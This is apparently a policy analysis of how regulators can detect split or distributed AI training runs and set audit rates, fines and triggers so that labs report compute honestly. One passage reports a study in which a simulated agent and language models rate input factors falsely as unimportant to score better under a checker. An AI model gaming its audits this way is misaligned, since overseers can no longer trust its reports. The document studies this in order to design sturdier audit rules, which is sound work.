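*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect when a customer has split up a run, using data that providers mostly collect already. For each job, the provider records the total number of operations, their rate, and the bandwidth between machines. It also records how much data the customer's jobs exchange with one another, and may ask the customer what each job is for.

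The method first sorts the jobs. A job counts as "training" if the customer declares it as such, or if its operations, speed and bandwidth all exceed set levels. If only one or two do, it counts as "potentially training". The level for operations has to be well below the legal threshold to catch the pieces of a larger run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a level of 10^24.

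The method then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible stretch of time. It combines jobs that ran one after another, jobs that ran side by side while exchanging a lot of data, and mixtures of the two. If five consecutive jobs used 3 × 10^25 operations each, none would exceed the American threshold, but their total of 1.5 × 10^26 would, so the provider would mark that customer for inspection. It would also mark a customer whose jobs had a combined speed high enough to train a frontier model in less than three or four years.

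Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record the necessary measurements without violating customers' privacy.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers share information about large jobs with one another or with a central body.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months, so a method that forces it to take three years or more has succeeded.

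Sharing is the hardest of these to arrange. Seferis and Fist regard it as mainly a political and legal problem, since the United States, Europe and China would have to coordinate. Without sharing, each provider would see only its own part of a divided run. When a lab trains in its own data centres, the method also needs someone independent to hold the records.

Seferis and Fist argue from these assumptions and report no test on real workloads, noting that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. Even without a test, their argument is convincing that a customer can disguise a job by adding activity but can't remove the operations that training requires. The rate of false alarms does need testing. A company that serves a popular model to millions of people also performs an enormous number of operations at high speed, so its jobs could count as "potentially training"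 and would eventually add up to any threshold. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because so few customers are this large. In practice, their method might flag nearly every frontier lab, and inspectors would still have to find out which ones had divided a run.

They identify one case in which the method would fail: a run whose parallel parts need to exchange almost no data. The experiments they cited when assessing that risk had trained models of up to 1 billion parameters across separate sites.

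### When a run is spread over many sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that developers can increasingly train large models across many separate sites, which weakens rules based on the size of a single computing cluster. Rahman uses a simulator fitted to published experiments. The largest of these trained a 72-billion-parameter model, but with far less compute than a frontier run, so his exact figures for the largest runs are uncertain. He considers the approach unattractive today because of its extra cost, though a developer facing strict limits might accept it.

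The finding matters most for proposals such as the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which relies on registering every cluster above a certain size. Rahman, who works at the institute that drafted the treaty, wants to amend it. A rule that counts a model's total compute still applies when the developer splits training across many sites, but regulators would have more trouble finding the run.

He rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by the burden on everyone else:

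| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold for clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

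Rahman recommends the first four. A chip registry is especially useful here because distributed training is inefficient and needs more chips in total, so a developer would struggle to collect enough unregistered ones. Most chips already in use can't help confirm their location, but future chips could do so by responding to signals from known servers. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. If many chips stopped responding at once, that would also be a warning.

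Current and proposed rules define a cluster by its speed. Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, because memory limits the size of the model a site can hold. He estimates this would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by about 50%. It would also force the developer to run more sites, giving inspectors more places to find evidence. Inspectors would need to visit suspected sites at the same time, since some forms of distributed training can continue after losing a few sites.

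He adds financial investigation to the list, because anyone training on this scale has to buy a lot of hardware, and authorities could audit organisations they suspect of undisclosed purchases. He has little faith in monitoring internet traffic, since most of it is encrypted and the volumes can be unremarkable. Seferis and Fist, however, expect the data passing between parts of a divided run to reveal it. Both views may be right, because a cloud provider can measure much more about the machines it operates than an internet company can learn from encrypted traffic. But the cloud provider's records become less useful as a developer relies more on its own scattered hardware.

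### Whistleblowers

An employee may know things that no meter or satellite can detect, such as whether the lab's managers knowingly reported a false figure. Whistleblowing can expose false reports as well as undeclared runs, and it requires no new chips.

The usual model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite Merrill Lynch, which misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. After three whistleblowers came forward, the company settled for $415 million, and the three were awarded a total of $83 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman reports has passed the US Senate, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export controls. Rahman would like a similar programme for unauthorised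 training runs.

The chance that someone speaks up depends on how many people know. If each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting, the sampling formula gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one report from ten people and 95 per cent from 59. But colleagues don't decide independently, and the same loyalty or fear may keep them all quiet. Rahman thinks whistleblowing would work well against distributed training because so many people would have to install and maintain the equipment. A false figure in a report might involve only a handful of people.

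Whether a reward is large enough to encourage reporting also depends on the size of the penalty. A reward of 10 to 30 per cent of California's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000 per violation, which may not be enough for a well-paid engineer to risk a career. The same share of a €600 million European fine would be €60 million to €180 million.

A determined lab might also try to stop its staff from contacting the authorities. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees, so that no employee has to contact the authorities first. In a compute audit, the interviewees would include the engineers who schedule work on the chips.

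## How likely must an audit be to make honest reporting pay?

An audit deters a lab from misreporting only if the lab expects to lose more from a false report than it gains. The economist Gary Becker analysed lawbreaking this way in his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*. He argued that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. Offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain or lose, and needn't have unusual motives. Becker allowed that some people are less willing than others to break the law, and they need less deterrence. The calculation is simplest for a lab with no scruples, which is also the hardest to deter.

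### The deterrence condition

Let G be the lab's gain from understating its training compute, such as the money and time it saves on evaluations, security and paperwork. Let F be the sanction, expressed in money. The lab pays F only if an auditor checks its report, which happens with probability p, and finds the violation, which happens with probability d. A false report therefore costs p × d × F on average, and honesty pays when

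p × d × F ≥ G

The audit probability must be at least G / (d × F). The burden of being audited does not affect this minimum, because honest and dishonest labs are equally likely to be audited.

This version assumes that the lab keeps its gain even when the auditor catches it. A regulator that corrects the figure can often take some of the gain away, by imposing the duties the lab was avoiding. If the lab loses all of it, a false report brings G with probability 1 − pd and costs F with probability pd, and the condition becomes

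p × d ≥ G / (G + F)

Whether a caught lab keeps its gain matters little when the fine is far larger than the gain, but a lot when the two are similar. If F equals G, only certain detection deters a lab that keeps its gain, while a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter one that loses it. Some gains are hard to take back, such as the customers a lab won by releasing its model three months early, so a cautious regulator would use the stricter formula, which assumes the lab keeps its gain.

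Both formulas assume that the lab is neutral towards risk. A 10 per cent chance of losing $500 million and a 1 per cent chance of losing $5 billion both cost $50 million on average, but a lab that dislikes risk would be deterred more by the larger fine, and a lab that likes risk would be deterred more by the smaller, likelier one. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of punishment usually had a larger effect than its severity. In his theory, this means that the offenders liked risk. The studies are weak grounds for assuming the same of a company with shareholders and lawyers.

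Raising the audit probability p costs money for auditors and courts, while a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the treasury. Setting enormous fines and auditing very rarely would therefore save money, but legislatures cap fines. If the cap is low enough, even auditing every training run won't make honest reporting pay.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a lab would gain $50 million by misreporting, and an audit has a 50 per cent chance of finding the violation. If the fine is $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation, the lab expects to pay $0.5 million even if the auditor checks every report, which is a hundredth of what it gains. If the lab also had to give up the gain when caught, misreporting would still be profitable on average, because the auditor would have to catch 98 per cent of false reports to deter it and can catch only half.

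With a fine of $600 million, which is 3 per cent of a $20 billion turnover, the required audit probability is

50 / (0.5 × 600) ≈ 17 per cent

or about one report in six. If the lab also forfeits its gain, 15 per cent is enough. The smallest fine that could deter this lab at all is $100 million, and then only if the auditor checks every report.

The 17 per cent is the chance that an auditor ever checks the report. If the auditor can reopen a report for six years, a 3 per cent chance each year adds up to about the same. This works only if the lab keeps its records and cares as much about a fine in the sixth year as about one today.

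The answer moves a great deal with d and G. For a fine of $600 million, the required audit probabilities are:

| Gain from misreporting | d = 0.05 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 33% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| $50 million | Impossible | 42% | 17% | 9% |
| $200 million | Impossible | Impossible | 67% | 37% |
| $500 million | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | 93% |

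Doubling d halves the number of audits the regulator needs, so better records can be a cheaper deterrent than more auditors. For an undeclared run, d might be 0.05, and at that level fines and audits can deter a lab from hiding the run only if it has little to gain.

### When auditors accuse honest labs

An honest lab also runs a risk if audits produce false alarms. Let a be the chance that an audit wrongly finds an honest lab guilty, and suppose the lab then pays the same fine as a guilty one. Honesty costs the lab p × a × F on average, and the condition becomes

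p × (d − a) × F ≥ G

A fine deters misreporting only to the extent that it falls more often on labs that misreport than on labs that don't. If an audit is as likely to lead to a fine for an honest lab (a) as for one that misreports (d), audits give labs no incentive to report honestly, however frequent they are.

OVIG's false-alarm rates of about 3 and 23 per cent for an audit of 59 checks suggest a plausible range for a. In the $50 million example, a rate of 3 per cent raises the required audit probability only slightly, to 18 per cent. A rate of 23 per cent raises it to 31 per cent, and an honest lab would then expect to lose about $43 million on each report. Some labs might decide not to train in that jurisdiction, and others might count their compute as broadly as possible to avoid penalties.

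A stricter test helps deterrence if it raises d by more than it raises a, but it can still leave everyone worse off. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter on the theory of verification, notes that both the inspector and the inspected party want to avoid false alarms. Rasmusen (1995) counts false convictions as part of the social cost of crime, along with the direct harm and the care that courts take. He finds that the best penalty and the best level of care sometimes jump as the harm grows, instead of rising smoothly.

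### The inspection game

So far p has been a number that the regulator chooses. In practice, an auditor with a limited budget decides each time whether an audit is worthwhile, and a lab tries to guess what the auditor will do. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s. Researchers have since applied it to tax, pollution and fare-dodging.

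To turn the example into a game, suppose an audit costs $2 million (c). A false report that nobody catches costs the public $40 million, and a catch prevents all of that loss, so the auditor's benefit from a catch (B) is $40 million. If the auditor cares about the public's losses as well as its own budget, the average payoffs in millions of dollars are:

| | Lab reports honestly | Lab misreports |
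|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks | Lab 0, auditor −2 | Lab −250, auditor −22 |
| Auditor doesn't check | Lab 0, auditor 0 | Lab +50, auditor −40 |

No cell in this table is stable. If the lab is always honest, the auditor saves $2 million by not auditing. Once the auditor stops auditing, the lab gains $50 million by misreporting. That makes audits worthwhile again, and regular audits lead the lab back to honest reporting.

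The only equilibrium is one in which each side keeps the other guessing. The auditor must check just often enough that the lab gains nothing on average from misreporting, which gives

p* = G / (d × F) ≈ 17 per cent

The lab must misreport just often enough that an audit pays for itself on average. An audit catches a false report with probability q × d, where q is the share of false reports, so

q* = c / (d × B) = 2 / (0.5 × 40) = 10 per cent

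The audit probability is the same as in the simple deterrence condition, but a tenth of reports are false.

The fine doesn't appear in the formula for q*, so raising it has no lasting effect on honesty. If the legislature doubled it to $1.2 billion, labs would at first misreport less, so audits would find less and the auditor would do fewer of them. The audit probability would fall to about 8 per cent, where misreporting is again no worse for a lab than honesty, and the share of false reports would return to 10 per cent. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* describes how Tsebelis and Holler used results like this to argue that the economic approach to law enforcement is unlikely to yield clear-cut predictions.

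Under the formula, halving the cost of an audit to $1 million or doubling the benefit from a catch cuts false reports to 5 per cent. Raising d from 0.5 to 1 has the same effect and also halves the number of audits. Standard record formats and access to cloud providers' data could therefore reduce false reports more than a bigger fine would, if the auditor is free to decide case by case.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply almost the same game to the training of AI models. One model writes code and another decides whether to audit it, and they also find that stronger penalties weaken the incentive to audit. Their auditor also incurs a loss when it flags good work. In the compute example, suppose each false accusation costs the auditor $20 million in lawsuits and lost credibility. The auditor becomes more reluctant to check anyone, so the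 share of false reports rises from 10 per cent to about 13 per cent if the false-alarm rate is 3 per cent, and to 27 per cent if the false-alarm rate is 23 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues add that players who adjust gradually don't generally settle at this equilibrium. Labs and regulators probably wouldn't either. Auditing would likely lapse in quiet years and surge after a scandal, so the share of false reports wouldn't hold steady at 10 per cent.

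### What changes if the auditor can commit?

This assumes that the auditor can't make a binding promise. Suppose instead that it announces it will check 17 per cent of reports, whatever it expects to find, and the lab believes the announcement. Misreporting no longer benefits the lab, so it reports honestly. Avenhaus and his co-authors use the term "leadership" for an inspector announcing a strategy and committing to it, and they think it suits inspection games naturally.

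Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves the general result for games like the one in the table. An inspector who commits first chooses the same audit probability as before, but the inspected party now acts legally. At exactly that probability, the lab is indifferent between honest and dishonest reporting. But the auditor could always make honesty the better choice by promising a slightly higher probability, so the only stable outcome is honesty.

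Without commitment, false reports and audits together cost the auditor an average of $4 million per report. With commitment, the auditor pays only for the audits, about $0.3 million per report. Commitment also makes higher fines useful again, because doubling the fine halves the number of audits the auditor has to promise in order to keep the labs honest.

The promise is hard to keep. If the scheme works, audits find nothing year after year, and finance ministry officials will ask why the public is paying for them. A legislature could protect the scheme by writing a minimum share of reports to audit into law and funding the audits regardless of their results. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the other side can verify. A public lottery among filed reports would also let labs verify the odds. The AI Act sets no minimum share, so the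 Commission is currently in the position of an auditor that has made no promise.

A fixed number of audits per year deters misreporting only until the audits run out. In the sequential games that von Stengel studies, the inspected party can count the inspector's visits. Under leadership, where the inspector commits to a strategy first, the inspected party behaves while any visits remain and violates as soon as they run out. Suppose a lab files four reports a year, and the auditor can do only one audit, which would certainly detect a violation. By von Stengel's formulas, with the $50 million gain and the $600 million fine, the auditor should save the audit for the last report 80 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent of years, the audit comes earlier and the lab can safely misreport afterwards. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspection instead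 of a number. Each report would then carry a risk of being audited, even if the auditor had visited the week before.

An auditor that commits its budget to random checks in advance has less left for new leads. Leshem's *Commitment versus Flexibility* examines cases in which the offender moves first and the enforcer responds to what it sees, which earlier writers had dismissed on the grounds that nobody can credibly commit to breaking the law. A lab could, however, move first by openly adopting a narrow counting rule, publishing it, and leaving the regulator to decide whether it is worth disputing. Random audits would add little in that case, because the regulator already knows what the lab did.

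### Closer scrutiny after a violation

When fines are too low to deter in a single case, the regulator can still use a lab's record to decide how often to audit it. According to *Regulatory dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the pollution violations it saw, and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms often complied. The economist Winston Harrington proposed a model in 1988 to explain this, in which the agency inspects firms more or less often depending on their past behavior. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) explain that a firm may then comply even though compliance costs more than the expected penalty in any one period.

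An example with labs shows why. Suppose the gain from misreporting is still $50 million, but the law caps the fine at $40 million. Even an auditor who checked every report and caught every violation couldn't deter a lab that considered only its current report. The auditor therefore divides labs into two groups, checking a fifth of reports from labs in good standing and every report from labs on a watch list. A lab goes on the list when the auditor catches it misreporting, and each honest report it then files gives it a 50 per cent chance of coming off. The lab values gains and losses at its next report at 90 per cent of the same gains and losses now.

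In good standing, the lab misreports, because a false report earns it an average of $42 million after fines. On the watch list, a false report earns only $10 million and keeps the lab on the list. An honest report gives up that $10 million for an even chance of returning to good standing, and that chance is worth about $26 million to the lab. So the lab reports honestly until it gets off the list, then misreports again. Over time, about 29 per cent of its reports are honest. The auditor checks 43 per cent of all reports. If it spread those audits evenly, the lab would never report honestly.

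Harrington's idea therefore makes weak fines more effective. In this example it would still work with a fine of about $22 million, which is less than half the gain, but not with a fine of $1 million. It also leaves most reports in the example false, so it is a poor substitute for an adequate fine where a legislature is willing to set one.

*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond 1999) shows that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Neither assumption is true of AI labs. A rule that would make a rich lab report honestly while on the watch list might have no effect on a rival with more to gain from misreporting. In Cason and Gangadharan's experimental test of the scheme, participants also responded less sharply than the theory predicted.

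*Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for the pollution puzzle, in which the agency tolerates violations in some places to win more compliance in others. The European Commission could try something similar, since it supervises the same labs on copyright, safety and incident reporting. It might be lenient about a late document from a lab whose compute records were in order. But other labs would have to understand the bargain, and an outsider could easily mistake it for favouritism.

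### How should governments pay auditors?

The auditor in these models works for the public, but Illinois relies on private auditors, who need an incentive to be thorough. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, in which each player tends to copy others who are doing better. The companies choose between safe and unsafe development, but the same reasoning applies to a choice between true and false compute reports.

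An auditor in the model can spend one unit of profit on good methods, which detect unsafe behaviour 60 per cent of the time, or save the money and detect nothing. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave, but the government can't tell good auditors from bad.

Bova and colleagues find that paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch does not sustain safe development. A company with a good auditor behaves safely, so the auditor earns no bounty to cover what it spent on its methods. Auditors learn to stop investing, and companies then return to unsafe development. A bounty could also tempt auditors to exaggerate what they find.

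Bova and colleagues recommend "Vigilant Incentives", which pay every auditor for each company it covers and take the money back if the government finds that the auditor missed something. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of good methods, and they set it at 1.2 units. A good auditor whose client behaves keeps 0.2 units after costs, while a bad auditor whose client misbehaves ends with nothing. In the model, this supports much more good auditing, though some auditors still grow complacent and some companies take advantage of that. If the payment is much higher, auditors keep investing even where the risks are low, and slow down companies that society would rather leave alone.

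The government can take the money back only if it discovers what the auditor missed. Bova and colleagues say this takes strong public monitoring of the AI market. This could be the weak point for compute, because a false figure that passes an audit may never be discovered. If the government discovered only a quarter of the misses, the payment would have to exceed four times the cost of good methods. The government could discover more of them by re-auditing a random sample of the reports that private auditors had passed.

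Commitment helps the public only if the auditor would rather see no violations than catch them. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) shows that public enforcers who profit from violations may choose weak monitoring because strong deterrence would cut their revenue. In the $50 million example, suppose the auditor earns $40 million per catch and bears none of the public's loss. It would do best to promise to audit slightly less than one report in six. Every lab would then misreport, and the auditor would make nearly $3 million per report after costs. If it audited slightly more often, the labs would report honestly and it would earn nothing. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* also finds that inspectors' incentives have perverse effects when the inspector can commit.

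Rewards for whistleblowers are also bounties, but this flaw affects them less because an employee who already knows that a figure is false doesn't have to investigate.

### How well do the assumptions fit AI labs?

Only about a dozen developers had publicly disclosed models above the European threshold by mid-2025. The payments that Bova and colleagues recommend could be less effective with so few developers, since they work less well in the model with 10 AI companies than with 50. But having few developers also limits the cost of audits. If twelve labs each file one report per year, auditing one in six costs $4 million and auditing all twelve costs $24 million. A promise to audit every report would also be easy to verify. How a regulator should divide a smaller budget among reports is a separate problem.

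The maximum fine often overstates F. A regulator may ask for less, a court may reduce it, and a government may hesitate to punish a national champion. If the lab in the example expects to pay $200 million instead of $600 million, the required audit probability rises from 17 to 50 per cent. Fines based on turnover are also low for young companies. A start-up may gain as much from an early release as a lab twenty times its size, but with a turnover of $1 billion it would face a fine of at most $30 million at the 3 per cent rate. That wouldn't deter it from misreporting to gain $50 million, even if the auditor checked every report.

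G is even harder to know, because it depends on the state of the race between labs. Avoiding some paperwork may save a few million dollars, but months of lead over a rival could be worth billions. The regulator can't read this figure from the lab's accounts, and the lab has no reason to reveal it. It makes sense to guess high, because a few extra audits do less harm than a false report. With twelve reports a year, raising the audit probability from 17 to 50 per cent would take four more audits, cost $8 million, and deter gains of up to $150 million. But if the fine is $600 million, no audit probability would deter a gain of $1 billion, and the regulator would need other sanctions, such as keeping the model off the market.

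A lab publicly found to be dishonest may also lose customers, staff and goodwill. Becker measures punishment by its full monetary equivalent to the offender, so these losses belong in F. They might make a small fine effective. With a $1 million fine and audits of every report, the lab in the example would stay honest if it expected to lose another $99 million from damage to its reputation. With audits of one report in six, it would have to expect a loss of $599 million. Such a loss is plausible if a lab invented its figures, but much less so if the lab can describe the affair as a disagreement about whether to count synthetic data. A false accusation would also damage an honest lab's reputation, possibly before the lab could clear its name.

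If a lab misreports to avoid safety tests and its model then causes a disaster, a fine won't undo the damage, and the lab may not survive to pay it. The deterrence condition compares only what the lab gains with what it loses, so it leaves out the size of the possible harm. That size still matters for how much the public should spend on audits and when they should happen. In the inspection game, B is the harm that catching a false report can still prevent. If the auditor arrives after release and can prevent only a quarter of the $40 million loss, B falls to $10 million, and the share of false reports rises from 10 to 40 per cent unless the auditor has committed to its audits in advance.

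## Where should the audit trigger be set?

Auditing only runs declared above the legal threshold covers the models that worry regulators most, but it misses any lab that avoids duties by falsely reporting a figure below the threshold. Such a report has no chance of being audited, so no fine can deter it. The yearly audits in Illinois have this fault.

Auditing a training run whose reported compute is above the threshold can still uncover careless counting or neglected safety duties. But it will rarely uncover a lie about compute that benefits the lab, because the lab has the same duties whether it reports 4 × 10^25 FLOP or 8 × 10^25.

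A regulator can't check low compute figures unless it collects them, so the reporting threshold should be lower than the threshold for the main duties. Europe's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP comes close to serving this purpose, but it covers many models. Pistillo and colleagues counted more than 200 above it, up from two in 2017. A regulator could instead ask for figures only from runs above a tenth of the main legal threshold. A lab with a run over 10^25 FLOP would then have to understate its compute more than tenfold to avoid reporting it, and chip records should reveal a gap that large.

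### Why tax auditors look at low reports

*Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) compares random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the tax authority audits everyone who reports an income below a certain level and nobody else. It finds that random audits never do better than the best cutoff rule. If taxes and fines are fixed sums, a cutoff rule is also the cheapest way to get truthful reports.

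*The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine article about this research, describes how people respond when anyone who reports an income below a cutoff is certain to be audited. High earners can safely understate their income down to the cutoff, but no further. People whose income is below the cutoff tell the truth because they know they will be audited. The authority therefore spends its whole budget auditing people who have no reason to lie, but it has to continue because high earners would otherwise start to report low incomes.

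Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, looked for the most efficient audit rule of any kind. In their model, the auditor sets how much each person pays, the probability of auditing each report, and how much to take after an audit. They found that the audit probability should fall as reported wealth rises, and that the highest report needs no audit. In their example, half the population has one unit of wealth, a quarter has two and a quarter has three, and an audit costs one unit. The best scheme audits 60 per cent of those who report one unit, 20 per cent of those who report two, and nobody who reports three.

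Low reports draw audits because wealthier people would like to make them, not because the auditor suspects the poor. Border and Sobel show that there is no reason to audit a report that nobody would want to make falsely, and a report of compute above the threshold is usually one that no lab would want to fake.

Their scheme also rewards honesty. The person with two units hands over both, then gets both back if an audit confirms the report. Border told Caltech's magazine that he didn't expect such rebates to become law, partly because honest people who weren't audited would get nothing. A compute regulator could adopt a milder version and pay the audit costs of any lab that passes.

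Both results depend on the auditor being committed to its policy. If Border and Sobel's scheme works, everyone tells the truth, so the auditor knows that each audit will find nothing and may require it to pay a rebate. Border and Sobel also consider an auditor that people expect to take everything after an audit, whether or not they told the truth. Its best policy is to always audit some reports and never audit the rest, which generally raises less money than their scheme.

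Reinganum, Wilde and Michael Graetz later modeled a tax authority that can't commit to an audit policy in advance. It still audits some low reports and has no reason to audit high ones, but some of the low reports remain false. In the basic version, the number of audits and the number of lies don't depend on how many taxpayers are willing to cheat, because each of them cheats less often when there are more of them. If the same held for compute, a regulator could plan its audits without knowing how many labs are willing to misreport.

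Under an income tax, reporting a lower income saves more tax, whereas every figure below a single compute threshold saves a lab the same duties. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study threshold decisions, such as giving a benefit to every applicant whose score is high enough. They find that the auditor should be equally likely to check every report that could be a profitable lie, while skipping reports that must be true and always checking any that must be false. If the auditor checked some of the doubtful reports more often, liars would switch to the others. The same reasoning applies to labs, although they gain from reporting a figure below the threshold rather than above it.

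### Twenty runs and four audits

Suppose labs declare 20 runs in a year, 5 above the threshold and 15 below, and the auditor can carry out four audits. As in the earlier example, a lab would gain $50 million from a false low report, the fine is $600 million, and an audit detects a false report half the time. Deterring false reports then requires an audit probability of about 17 per cent.

| Use of the four audits | Chance of auditing a false low report | Largest gain deterred |
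|---|---|---|
| Four of the 5 high reports | 0% | None |
| Four drawn from all 20 reports | 20% | $60 million |
| Three drawn from the 15 low reports, one held back | 20%, plus any effect of the fourth | At least $60 million |
| Four drawn from the 15 low reports | 27% | $80 million |

The first rule gives each high report an 80 per cent chance of an audit, but it fails completely because it leaves no audits for the low reports. Choosing four of all 20 reports at random gives each a 20 per cent chance, which is enough to deter this lab, but on average one of the four audits goes to a high report. Choosing three of the 15 low reports at random gives each of them the same 20 per cent chance and leaves one audit for the auditor to use as they like.

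The best use for that audit is probably a lead, such as a complaint from an employee or a figure that conflicts with a cloud provider's bill. Suppose leads point to 30 per cent of false low reports. The auditor would check those, and the random draw would still give the other 70 per cent a one-in-five chance. The total is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44 per cent

which is well above the 27 per cent from a fourth random audit. Holding the audit back is worthwhile if leads point to more than about 8 per cent of false reports. This assumes that few leads are wrong and that two good ones don't arrive in the same year. A wrong lead would do limited damage, because the three random audits are enough to deter this lab by themselves. If no lead arrives, the auditor can add the fourth audit to the draw.

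Outside records can also reduce the number of low reports that need checking. Even at 60 per cent utilisation, the top of the normal range, 2,000 H100s need about 96 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. If reliable records show that a lab had no more chips than that, and had them for only 90 days, its run must have been below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the auditor can rule out 5 of the 15 low reports in this way. The same three audits, spread over the remaining 10, raise each report's chance of being audited from 20 to 30 per cent.

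### A floor that no report can avoid

A random floor is a minimum chance of an audit that applies to every report, whatever figure it contains. The auditor can raise the chance above this minimum when something looks wrong, but a lab can't get below it by reporting a different figure.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a floor in a different setting. A language model answers a question, then rates how much each part of the input affected its answer. A checker changes one part at a time to see whether the answer changes, but can check only some of the parts. Even an honest rating tends to lose points when checked, because each check is repeated only a few times and the result is noisy. If the checker concentrates on parts rated important, the model can therefore score better by rating parts as unimportant.

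Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always picks the ratings with the best expected score. When checks followed the ratings, it rated only 63 per cent of the parts truthfully and gave the rest a zero. When checks ignored the ratings, all its ratings were truthful. Under a mixed rule that kept 10 per cent of the checks as a floor and let the rest follow the ratings, about 98 per cent of its ratings were truthful. Language models responded the same way when they saw a table of the payoffs, but much less strongly when they had to work out the incentives themselves.

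This result concerns explanations given by language models, so it isn't direct evidence about companies. The formal proof is also narrow. It compares complete honesty only with rating everything at zero, and only the simulations cover partial distortions. But part of the mechanism also applies to labs. An audit takes staff time and disrupts work even at an honest lab. If that costs the lab $5 million and the auditor checks four of the five high reports, a lab can save another $4 million on average by reporting a low figure. This extra reason to understate disappears when high and low reports are equally likely to be audited.

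The 10 per cent figure is too low for this example. A tenth of four audits is 0.4 audits a year, which gives each of the 20 reports a 2 per cent chance of being audited, far below the 17 per cent that deterrence requires. A small floor was enough to change the simulated agent's behaviour because the agent understated only to avoid small penalties from noise, whereas a lab may have $50 million at stake. The floor should be calculated from the deterrence condition. In this example, a floor of 17 per cent would take 2.5 audits a year for the low reports alone or 3.3 for all 20.

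The floor has to be public, since it deters only labs that know about it. It is less clear whether to publish the rules for the remaining audits. DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022) note that it is generally better in theory to announce a threshold below which the audit risk jumps, if the tax authority can commit to its audit rules and taxpayers are risk-neutral. They list Australia, Greece, Mexico, France and Israel among the countries that disclose some of their audit rules.

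According to a 1986 account in Caltech's magazine, the US tax authority kept its main formula for choosing audits secret. Every two or three years it audited 50,000 returns at random and used the results to build a score for choosing other returns to audit. Random audits of compute could similarly show which warning signs go with false figures. With only three audits a year, though, a regulator would learn very slowly and have to rely on judgement for a long time.

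### What should raise the odds?

Several signals could raise the chance of an audit above the floor. They differ most in how much they depend on the figure the auditor wants to check.

| Trigger | Example | Depends on the lab's own figure? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of compute | Every report above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Misses false low reports |
| Margin below the threshold | Reports between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Misses larger understatements |
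| Rank | The 10 to 20 largest runs | Yes, and on rivals' figures | Labs can't predict whether it will cover them |
| Cluster size | Labs with more than 10,000 H100s | No | Reveals what a lab could train, which may differ from what it did |
| Capability results | A model that does far better than its reported compute suggests | Partly | Also picks out labs with better methods |
| Mismatch | A cloud bill that implies twice the reported compute | Partly | Needs independent records |

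Estornell and colleagues' equal audit odds rest on the assumption that every lie is equally easy to hide. With compute, a small understatement can pass for an ordinary difference between two estimates, while a large one is harder to explain. The regulator should therefore try to equalise p × d across reports, where p is the chance of an audit and d is the chance that the audit detects a false figure. Suppose an audit detects 50 per cent of false figures in the upper half of the range below the threshold and 90 per cent of those in the lower half. The required audit probabilities are then 17 and 9 per cent. If 5 of the 15 reports below the threshold are in the upper half and 10 are in the lower half, the regulator needs about 1.8 audits a year, compared with 2.5 if it audits all 15 at the higher rate.

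A margin alone would be much less useful, because a lab could report a figure just below it. The floor covers those reports too.

Pistillo and colleagues describe a safety buffer below the threshold for another reason. Techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a buffer that allowed for this would start between 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A buffer that wide might be sensible for testing models for dangerous abilities, but it is far wider than an auditor needs to catch understated compute figures.

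Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best when they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. One way is to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run, so that it rises as the largest runs grow. They admit that this would make it harder for labs to plan, and that labs might disclose information strategically to influence the threshold. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If the lab that trained it reported only 3 × 10^26, the threshold would fall to 3 × 10^25 and might cover smaller rivals.

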